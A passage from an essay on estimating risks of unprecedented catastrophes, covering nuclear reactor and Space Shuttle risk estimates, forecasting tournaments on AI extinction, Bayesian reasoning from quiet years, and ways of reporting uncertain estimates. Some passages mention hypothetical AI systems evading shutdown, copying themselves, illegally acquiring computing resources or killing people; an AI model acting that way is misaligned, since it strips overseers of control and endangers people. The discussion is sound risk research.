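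The objection is sound, and it applies equally to the defenders who had added the Navy's reactors when the count favoured them. It also suggests that a fairer test of WASH-1400 would count only American plants, which were its subject. By 2012 those plants had run for about 3,800 reactor-years, with one core melt. If each reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of a melt per year, the chance of at least one melt over that time was about 17 percent. This record therefore doesn't refute WASH-1400 or do much to confirm it.

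Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates for individual components in reactor risk models generally match experience, and that experts' early guesses about how often accidents would begin were too high. The gaps were in the list of scenarios. WASH-1400 dealt only briefly with fire, and analysts built detailed fire models after a serious one at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. They began to model reactors during shutdown after a French study found that the risk could then be comparable to the risk at full power. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju points out that if each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 100 billion.

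The engineers' figures for a single vessel or vent therefore deserve a good deal of trust, but their total deserves much less. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) similarly consider risk models weakest at estimating overall risk. They want to complement the models with statistics, including the record of lesser incidents that could have led to core damage. Siu and colleagues also accept that a large gap between the models and the accident counts is a reason to re-examine the models.

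### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers and engineers gave very different estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk. Before Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th mission, NASA's official figure was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, according to Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers gave figures of this order, while working engineers put the risk nearer one in 100.

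NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. The chance of exactly two losses was about 24 percent if the risk on every flight was one in 100, as the engineers estimated, but about one in 1.1 million if it was one in 100,000, as the managers estimated. Someone who was initially 99 percent confident in the managers' figure and gave the engineers' figure the remaining 1 percent should have ended up favouring the engineers' figure by about 2,700 to one.

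The engineers' figure also agreed with an outside view available before the accident. Feynman reports that a safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about one in 25. Allowing for early mistakes since corrected, Feynman thought one in 50 reasonable for a mature rocket, and a little under one in 100 possible with special care. NASA officials answered that the Shuttle carried people and was therefore much more reliable. That might have justified some improvement, but their figure of one in 100,000 required a failure rate 4,000 times lower than the raw record.

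Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. A retrospective analysis that NASA completed around the end of the programme in 2011 put the risk of losing the shuttle at roughly one in ten for each of those flights and about one in 90 for the last ones. At a constant risk of one in ten, the chance of flying 24 missions before the first loss was only 8 percent. The analysts knew how both shuttles were lost, so it would be unfair to judge estimates made in 1981 against their figures, but the 24 successes were plainly weak evidence of safety.

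### Forecasters

Some kinds of estimates have a better record than others. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, attribute weather forecasters' well-calibrated probabilities of rain to practice on many similar events and quick feedback. Doctors' estimates of whether patients will survive are also reasonably good, but financial analysts substantially overestimate how fast companies' earnings will grow. When people give ranges that they are 98 percent sure contain the true values of quantities that can be looked up, 20 to 45 percent of the true values typically fall outside, rather than 2 percent.

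A single prediction is little evidence of how well calibrated an expert is. In October 2005, researchers asked experts for the probability that H5N1 bird flu would spread efficiently between people within three years. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reproduces their answers. The virus did not spread that way, but an expert who had said 10 percent and one who had said 40 percent could both have been well calibrated.

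The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect scored forecasts with unprecedented risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. It asked 89 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts to estimate the chances of various catastrophes. The participants worked in teams, exchanged arguments and had incentives to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that the median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts, a gap that months of discussion did little to close.

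In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute scored the tournament's questions about the next few years. Superforecasters and experts did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. One question asked when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. The institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of the long-run risks.

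### Whether short-run accuracy carries over

These scores should arguably affect how far one trusts the long-run estimates, since a forecaster who does badly on questions that have been resolved gives readers one less reason to trust their other answers. Some habits that improve short-run forecasts, such as checking base rates and distinguishing a 2 percent chance from a 10 percent chance, should also help with long-run ones. Some short-run questions also concern steps on the way to the long-run event. For example, forecasters who expected AI to progress slowly may have put the risk by 2100 low partly for that reason, and if so, they should now raise it.

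Skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. Bailey found that six leading national laboratories gave much more realistic margins of error than most when they measured physical standards such as mass and length, but did no better than others when they measured chemicals, such as the mercury in salmon. If careful institutions can be well calibrated at one kind of measurement and not at another, there is little reason to assume that people who are good at predicting benchmark scores are also good at predicting extinction.

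The short-run questions also don't test probabilities of the relevant size. It takes many forecasts to find out whether events rated at 0.38 percent really happen 3 percent of the time. With a hundred independent forecasts, the chance that none of the events happens is 68 percent if the true rate is 0.38 percent, and 5 percent if it is 3 percent. Fewer forecasts would barely distinguish the two rates. The AI questions were also not independent, since faster general progress in language models would have made several of the forecasts too low at once.

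The experts' better forecast of the Olympiad result changes the tournament's pooled estimate of extinction risk less than one might expect. If a reader starts by weighting the experts and superforecasters equally, linear pooling gives about 1.7 percent. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If that success carried over fully to the question of extinction, the experts' weight would rise to 0.79 and the pooled estimate to 2.4 percent. It seems most reasonable to assume that the success carries over partly, mainly because the pace of AI is relevant to both questions, but even full trust in the experts would raise the estimate only to 3 percent. Readers can't tell from the scores whether both groups are wrong in the same direction.

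### Which estimates anyone can check

Every record in this section comes from a case with precedents or repetitions. Physicists can measure a constant again, operators ran hundreds of reactors, and NASA launched the Shuttle 135 times. If an estimate of the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe is too low, the error can never be added to such a record, because nobody would be left to record it. If the estimate is too high, the catastrophe does not occur, but that is also the most likely outcome under most correct estimates.

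Selection can also exaggerate errors. People repeat a measurement when they doubt it, as the lawyers in Ohio did, and writers on risk retell the Shuttle story because NASA's managers were so wrong. Nobody writes about an estimate of one in 100,000 for a machine that then ran without trouble, although that outcome would have been likely even if the true risk had been one in 1,000. The famous failures are therefore a poor guide to how often official estimates are too low. The studies of constants and projections are better evidence because they covered whole data sets.

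In those studies, error margins were most realistic where people had practised the same task and could check their results, as weather forecasters and the national laboratories could. They were less realistic in ordinary physics and much less so in projections of energy use and population. People who estimate the risk of unprecedented catastrophes get less feedback than any of these groups. If the pattern holds, their margins need at least as much widening as those of the energy forecasts, but we cannot tell from these studies how much more.

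## Why evidence settles little without a precedent

The record of a catastrophe that has never happened consists of the years in which it didn't happen. Humanity, for example, has had nuclear weapons for about 80 years without destroying itself. Those years are evidence of safety, but how low a probability they support depends mostly on choices an analyst makes before looking at them.

### What quiet years imply

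The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from its record. If the event happened in s of the last n years, its probability next year is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every annual probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After 80 years without the event, it gives 1/82, or 1.2 percent. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, now called the *Jeffreys prior*, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. It changes the formula to (s + ½)/(n + 1) and the estimate to 0.6 percent.

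An analyst could also start counting when our species appeared, about 200,000 years ago. By Laplace's rule, the chance of catastrophe next year is then about 1 in 200,000.

| Quiet years counted | Laplace, next year | Jeffreys, next year | Laplace, next hundred years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 80 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 0.05% |

Replacing Laplace's prior with Jeffreys's halves the estimate, while moving the starting date divides it by more than 2,400. Whether the earlier years are relevant is a reference class problem, and it depends on the cause of the catastrophe, since asteroids threatened people throughout that time and nuclear weapons did not. The first row applies to a technology that nobody has used yet, such as the councillor's plant. Its 50 percent chance of a leak in the first year comes entirely from the prior,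 because there is no evidence yet about such plants.

Both formulas are special cases of (s + a)/(n + a + b), where a and b describe the analyst's initial beliefs. When s is zero and n is large, the estimate is roughly a/n, so it is proportional to the value the analyst assumed for a. An analyst who set a at 0.001 and b at 1 would put the risk at about one in 81,000 after the same 80 years.

A record of 80 years without a catastrophe limits how high the risk can plausibly be. If the annual probability were 3.7 percent, there would be only a 5 percent chance of such a record. But the record hardly distinguishes between lower probabilities. It is 92 percent likely if the annual risk is one in a thousand and almost certain if the risk is one in a million, so it favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.08.

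### Observers find only worlds that survived

Even this upper limit is doubtful when the catastrophe would have left nobody to record it. Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets. In a safe universe all of them survive, and in a dangerous one only ten do. People on those ten planets see the same unbroken history as everyone in the safe universe. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that our survival therefore doesn't rule out a universe in which the average neighbourhood becomes sterile within 10,000 years and we have been lucky. This was the flaw in the collider safety argument that nobody noticed for five years.

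Someone might object that their own existence favours the safe universe, since they would probably never have existed in the dangerous one. How to reason from one's own existence is disputed. Tegmark and Bostrom looked for other evidence, starting with objects whose destruction would not have affected life on Earth. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. If one had, astronomers would still detect its gravity but would see no planet. Astronomers have also seen planets pass in front of other stars, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old.

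This evidence doesn't cover *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or observe it happening elsewhere. For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes destroy regions of space at a constant rate, the chance that a region survives for a time t is:

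e^(−t/τ)

Here τ (tau) is the average time before a region is destroyed. If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to survive for 5 billion years as for 9.1 billion. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this formula with an estimate of when habitable planets formed and concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

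Tegmark and Bostrom then applied the result to colliders. The Brookhaven safety review had suggested that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. If natural catastrophes happen at most once in a billion years, the annual risk from colliders is at most one in a trillion, which they call "reassuringly small".

Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. If the danger begins only when a planet forms, early and late planets have the same chance of surviving their first 4.6 billion years, so we can't infer the risk from the Earth's formation date. The objection is correct for asteroids and for strangelets, which would be unlikely to linger where a planet later formed. But vacuum decay would destroy the region,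 so no planet could form there afterwards. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom need the formation date only for vacuum decay, and that part of their argument seems to hold.

The figure for colliders is weaker. Kent pointed out that, under sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review supports a factor of only 10 instead of 1,000, which raises the limit to one in ten billion. The review's physicists thought those assumptions unlikely, but nobody had shown that the probability of the assumptions being true was small compared with one in a trillion.

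Tegmark and Bostrom's method works only for disasters that nature also produces. They say it sets no general limit on the risk of disasters that require certain technologies, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. Smaller disasters provide some evidence, since a nuclear war that killed a million people would have left plenty of survivors to record it, but an analyst has to extrapolate from that evidence to estimate the risk of extinction.

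### When rival accounts predict the same history

A more general argument against precise probabilities for such events doesn't depend on survivorship. In this argument, a probability is *canonical* if people with different but reasonable scientific frameworks would reach roughly the same figure from the available evidence. Its conclusion is that the probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are *non-canonical*, meaning that each figure mostly reflects the framework someone started with.

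Under Bayes's rule, the odds after seeing evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence on one account divided by its probability on the other. Suppose one account of a new technology gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and another gives 0.1 percent. Alice thinks the alarming account is 80 percent likely to be right, and Bob thinks it is 5 percent likely. By linear pooling, Alice's overall probability of catastrophe is 32 percent and Bob's is 2.1 percent.

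Both accounts predict that the next 20 years will be quiet. Suppose each quiet year favours the reassuring account by a factor of only 1.01, or 1.22 over the whole period. Alice's estimate falls to 30.7 percent and Bob's to about 1.8 percent, so they disagree almost as much as before. With a factor of 2 per year, the total would be about a million, and both estimates would end up near 0.1 percent.

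An impact by a large asteroid can also be unprecedented in human history, but its mechanism is known. Astronomers agree on how gravity works and on what each new observation implies about the asteroid's orbit. Suppose two of them begin with odds of 1 to 10 and 1 to 1,000 that an asteroid will hit the Earth. After three observations that are each 100 times as likely if the asteroid is on a collision course as if it is not, both are at least 99.9 percent sure of an impact.

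When people disagree about the mechanism, they can also react to the same evidence in opposite ways. If a new AI system finds thousands of security flaws, Alice may see a dangerous capability while Bob sees a tool for repairing software. Alice's initial odds on the alarming account are 76 times Bob's. If every observation narrowed that ratio by a factor of 1.1, they would agree after about 45 observations. If 45 percent of the observations widened it by the same factor instead, agreement would take about 450 observations on average. At 49 percent it would take about 2,300, and at 50 percent the ratio would have no tendency to narrow.

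In the formal version of the argument, the initial odds depend on how simple each account is, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Each extra bit halves the account's initial probability. People with different concepts are like programmers using different languages, so an account that is short for one may be long for another. Suppose the alarming account is ten bits shorter than the reassuring one in Alice's language and ten bits longer in Bob's. Alice then starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the alarming account, and Bob with odds of 1 to 1,024. Even if the evidence then favours the reassuring account by a factor of 4, Alice will give the alarming account a probability of 99.6 percent and Bob about 0.02 percent. A theorem limits how far apart their initial odds can be, because the difference in an account's length between the two languages cannot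 exceed the length of a program that translates between them.

A second difficulty is how to define the event. Some people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history can show that a loss is permanent, since people might recover after the record ends. Anyone who simulates the future and counts the catastrophes must therefore choose when to stop and judge the outcome, and two reasonable stopping rules can count different futures as catastrophes. This difficulty does not arise if the question is whether humanity will be extinct by 2100.

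One reply to the argument describes a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see a moon-sized one approaching. They can still use physics and geology to work out what will happen. Similarly, people arguing about AI draw on what they know of algorithms, economics and politics, and others challenge them with further facts. On this view, everyday evidence is more than enough for an ideal reasoner to settle the question, whatever its starting beliefs.

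Defenders of the argument answer that the inhabitants of that planet know how meteors work, whereas people disagree about the mechanism of an AI catastrophe, and that no amount of evidence can decide between two accounts that both predict it. This answer is valid, but it assumes that the accounts predict the same things, which no theorem can establish. An account that needs repeated amendments to fit events gets longer with each one, and so becomes less probable by the argument's own measure. Whether the likelihood ratio stays near 1 is a factual question about the particular accounts and evidence.

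The formal theory therefore adds less than it seems to, because nobody can calculate the length of a program that translates Alice's view of the world into Bob's. The theorem shows that a limit exists but not how large it is. The useful part is the short calculation with Bayes's rule. It leads to good practical advice, which is to look for earlier events that are more likely under one account than the other, and to get both sides to agree beforehand on what each event would mean. An example might be an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources.

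### Whether the numbers can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar doubts to government. They argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a forecast is the reason for a burdensome restriction, someone must be able to justify the forecast to a sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to do this.

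The *inductive* route is to count past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this can work even for unusual political events. In 2015, forecasters could treat Greece's possible exit from the eurozone as one of many failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on the central questions of whether superintelligent AI is possible and whether people would lose control of it.

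The *deductive* route is to calculate the risk from a trusted theory. For asteroids, scientists combine the two routes. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain, and it doesn't help estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

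In the remaining approach, which is *subjective*, forecasters rely on their own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". They note that in the persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least 100 times lower. The forecasters' written explanations contained few quantitative models. In one scenario, an AI accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

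Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does little to support an unexplained estimate of a rare event, because overestimating such events barely lowers a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent, with the true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. By their calculation, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95 percent sure that the first had the better logarithmic score (a standard measure of accuracy). They conclude that such overestimates are "empirically undetectable".

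That conclusion is too strong, because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, and the luck of which questions each one gets affects their scores far more than the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 110,000 would be enough. If those questions were only about events with true probabilities below 1 percent, roughly a thousand would be enough. Larger errors are even easier to detect. If someone gives 1 percent to events whose true probability is one in a million, probably none of them will happen in 300 independent forecasts. If 1 percent were right, the chance of that would be only 5 percent. The more serious problem is that none of these questions would be about human extinction.

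Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so anyone who allows for this possibility is guessing. This is true of a single model, but the records of retracted papers and mistaken error margins give a rough idea of how often such work fails. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the guesses are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting.

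Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and probably increases the risk, and they recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that uncertainty also weakens their own position, and asked how they could be so confident about restrictions and why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions because restrictions limit freedom, which is a defensible political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

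Another reader asked what forecasters assume about human behaviour when they estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Analysts can estimate how often asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody deflected them, and then work out what deflection would achieve. AI has no such baseline, because it exists only through human activity, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. Two forecasters may therefore disagree only because one assumes more precautions than the other.

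In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, gives a different reason for publishing forecasts. He observes that congressional hearings and policy workshops already assume that the risks are large enough to matter, though hardly anyone states their starting belief. Explicit forecasts make those beliefs visible, even if both the experts and the superforecasters are wrong. This seems right, but a forecast can show what someone believes without giving anyone else a reason to believe it, so Karger's point is compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say.

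### Why the answers spread so widely

In one survey, AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that such spreads arise partly because every such estimate contains some invented numbers and nothing limits how wrong they can be. Someone guessing Tanzania's population knows it is between ten thousand and a few billion, but a very small probability has no comparable lower limit.

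Even real data can leave the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe very uncertain. Researchers compiled a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the number of deaths followed a power law, in which the chance of an attack falls steadily as its size increases. titotal extended this power law to the whole human population and calculated a 3 in a billion chance of extinction through terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data covered only about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the calculation assumed that the same pattern held for another seven. If the trend curves slightly downward instead, the chance could be more than 1,000 times lower. The power law's exponent had also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

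The wording of a question can matter almost as much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up, it first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction through AI, the median fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million. titotal attributes this to *anchoring*, the tendency for a guess to stay close to numbers a person has just seen or is used to. The result is a strong reason to ignore quick surveys of the public, but weaker evidence about people who have thought about the question for months.

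titotal also warns against a mistaken form of humility. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might feel that it would be overconfident to be 99 percent sure that the Yellowstone supervolcano won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, and so say 5 percent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. Ignorance about an event is not a reason to think it has a substantial chance of happening, and a person can be very unsure of a probability while being confident that it is tiny.

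Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can make an estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed Trump had an even chance of surviving each of six stages, the same calculation as in the earlier six-step example. Silver later acknowledged that the estimate was far too low. titotal thinks the most likely reason is that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

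The list also includes more familiar biases. People may expect the future to resemble the present, or overrate a danger because they have seen it in a film. Researchers may exaggerate the importance of their own field, and a community may settle on the first number a respected member suggests. Some of these errors raise estimates and others lower them, so they help explain why estimates vary but not how to correct a particular one. They are also not enough to support Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that the estimates are mostly too high.

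### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagreed about existential risk from AI could identify evidence that would bring their views closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that 11 participants were sceptical of the risk and 11 were concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, chosen partly for the quality of their reasoning in the earlier tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

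The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. The project defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

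The median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 percent among the concerned. The debate contributed little to even this small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

A lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Unfamiliarity with the field may explain some disagreement among experts in general, but these sceptics had spent weeks studying the case for concern.

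The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, events whose outcome would change somebody's estimate. The institute turned the most promising into questions, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. Participants estimated the chance of each event and the chance of existential catastrophe if it happened. In the table, all figures are medians, and alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

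| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction through AI reaches 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
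| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 5% | 0.05% | 12% | 10% |

The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in practice. If evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but the sceptics gave such a finding a 1 percent chance. If evaluators didn't find this ability by the end of 2030, the concerned group's estimate would fall only to about 23 percent. This was one of the best questions for bringing the groups together, yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

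A progress report on alignment theory would be very informative to the concerned group but not at all to the median sceptic. Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely treat such a change as a sign of important new evidence than simply defer to it. But that question doesn't identify the evidence that would change those people's minds.

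Low estimates also limit how much anyone can expect to change their mind. A consistent forecaster's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. Someone at 0.1 percent can therefore see at most a 10 percent chance of moving to 1 percent or higher. The sceptics expect small changes partly because of this rule, and not necessarily because they are stubborn.

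The details of the table deserve limited trust because each median comes from at most 11 people, who often spent only ten minutes on a question. For example, the median concerned participant's estimate if two separate incidents occurred in which AI killed increasing numbers of people was 37 percent in the quick version of the question but 17 percent in a longer version. Participants also didn't say how they would respond if several surprising events occurred together, which might change their estimates much more than any one event.

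The exchange supports part of the argument about non-canonical probabilities. Most of the evidence that these participants could name and expected to see by 2030 had a likelihood ratio close to 1. But at least half of each group expected the best question to provide 5 to 10 percent as much information as learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

The two groups' frameworks also partly overlapped. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Asked about bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a severe loss of well-being, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance and the concerned group 40 percent. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected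 this by 2450.

Some of the remaining disagreement was about what kind of reasoning to trust. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and they gave such arguments more weight. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast interviews with prominent optimists and pessimists about AI, similarly found that the two sides disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about morality. Evidence can in principle settle disagreements about causes and forecasts, but a sceptic who expects the decisive change in 2450 has little reason to change their mind if 2030 is uneventful.

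## Reporting and acting on a doubtful estimate

People usually have to report and act on an estimate long before the evidence settles it. Take the earlier analyst whose argument gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe, against 0.1 percent from the record of comparable technologies. With a 30 percent chance that the argument was sound, linear pooling gave 6.1 percent. The analyst could report this state of belief in at least five ways:

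| Form of report | The analyst's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Single probability | 6.1% |
| Probability with its resilience | 6.1%, but 20% if a review finds the argument sound and 0.1% if it doesn't |
| Interval | 0.1% to 20% |
| Likelihood and confidence | Very unlikely, with low confidence |
| Belief and Plausibility | 6% and 76% |

### One number or two

The 6.1 percent estimate is enough for placing a single bet, because it already allows for the chance that the argument is unsound. A reader who doesn't know this may allow for that chance again. Giving the 6.1 percent a weight of 0.3 and the record a weight of 0.7 would lower the estimate to 1.9 percent without any new evidence.

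The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that to express a state of belief properly, "not one number but two are requisite". One gives the probability and the other the amount of knowledge behind it. Halldén, in *Weight of Evidence*, argues that the amount of knowledge raises two questions. One is whether the estimate would hold if the person included information they have so far left out. A doctor might tell a patient that about 1 percent of people die during an operation, then add that the technique has improved, or that the local surgeon has never performed it. The other is whether the estimate would hold after enquiries nobody has made yet. A district attorney who has ordered an arrest knows that any of twenty witnesses might still give the suspect an alibi.

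Resilience describes how little an estimate would change after further enquiry, so an analyst who reports it should specify which enquiry. The estimate of 6.1 percent would change a lot if a review settled whether the argument was sound, but hardly at all after another quiet year. A reader given only "6.1 percent, with low resilience" would not know which kind of evidence to look for.

### Intervals and sets of probabilities

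Some philosophers think any single figure would misrepresent evidence this vague. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates their view before arguing against it. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54 percent, is hard to defend. Defenders of imprecise probabilities would give a range, such as 10 to 80 percent, or a set of probability distributions that the evidence doesn't rule out. They don't think a faster computer would help, because the evidence itself is too unspecific.

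A range of 0.1 to 20 percent makes the analyst's doubt obvious but leaves out the weights. An analyst who was 90 percent sure of the argument would report the same range, although their single probability would be 18 percent. Readers may also mistake the range for a statistical margin of error.

New evidence can make a range wider. If a catastrophe's probability is put at 0.1 to 20 percent, and new evidence is ten times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the range becomes about 1 to 71 percent. Someone who starts with a range of 0 to 100 percent, to be as modest as possible, can never narrow it, because no evidence moves either end.

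### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. Its likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability. "Very likely" means at least 90 percent, "very unlikely" means at most 10 percent, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1 percent. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and has no numbers. The panel's authors judge confidence by the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree.

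With separate scales, the panel can mention an extreme possibility without inventing a probability for it. In its 2021 report, it gave a likely range of about 0.6 to 1 metre for sea level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists do not understand the ice sheets well enough.

The likelihood scale is too coarse for most catastrophic risks. A risk of one in 200 and a risk of one in a billion are both "exceptionally unlikely". People also misread the scale's terms. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, readers took the panel's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the official definitions specify. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the problem.

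The confidence scale doesn't show how to act on an estimate. If the analyst judges the catastrophe very unlikely but has low confidence in that judgment, a government can't tell whether to treat the risk as 6 percent or something much higher. The philosophers Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill have proposed linking the confidence scale to the probability scale. An analyst might have medium confidence that a probability is between 3 and 10 percent, and high confidence that it is between 0.1 and 20 percent. When more is at stake, a decision maker would demand more confidence and so use the wider range. This is a sensible use of the confidence scale, but the decision maker still needs a rule for making decisions with ranges.

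### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn recommends using two measures from a theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s to separate randomness from ignorance. *Belief* in an outcome is the strength of the evidence for it. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Suppose someone is about to roll a six-sided die but has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Belief in a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have one. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces might all have stars. A person who assumes that the unseen faces resemble the seen ones would put the probability at 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, is the share of faces that are unseen.

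Lohn writes the same information for a catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N).

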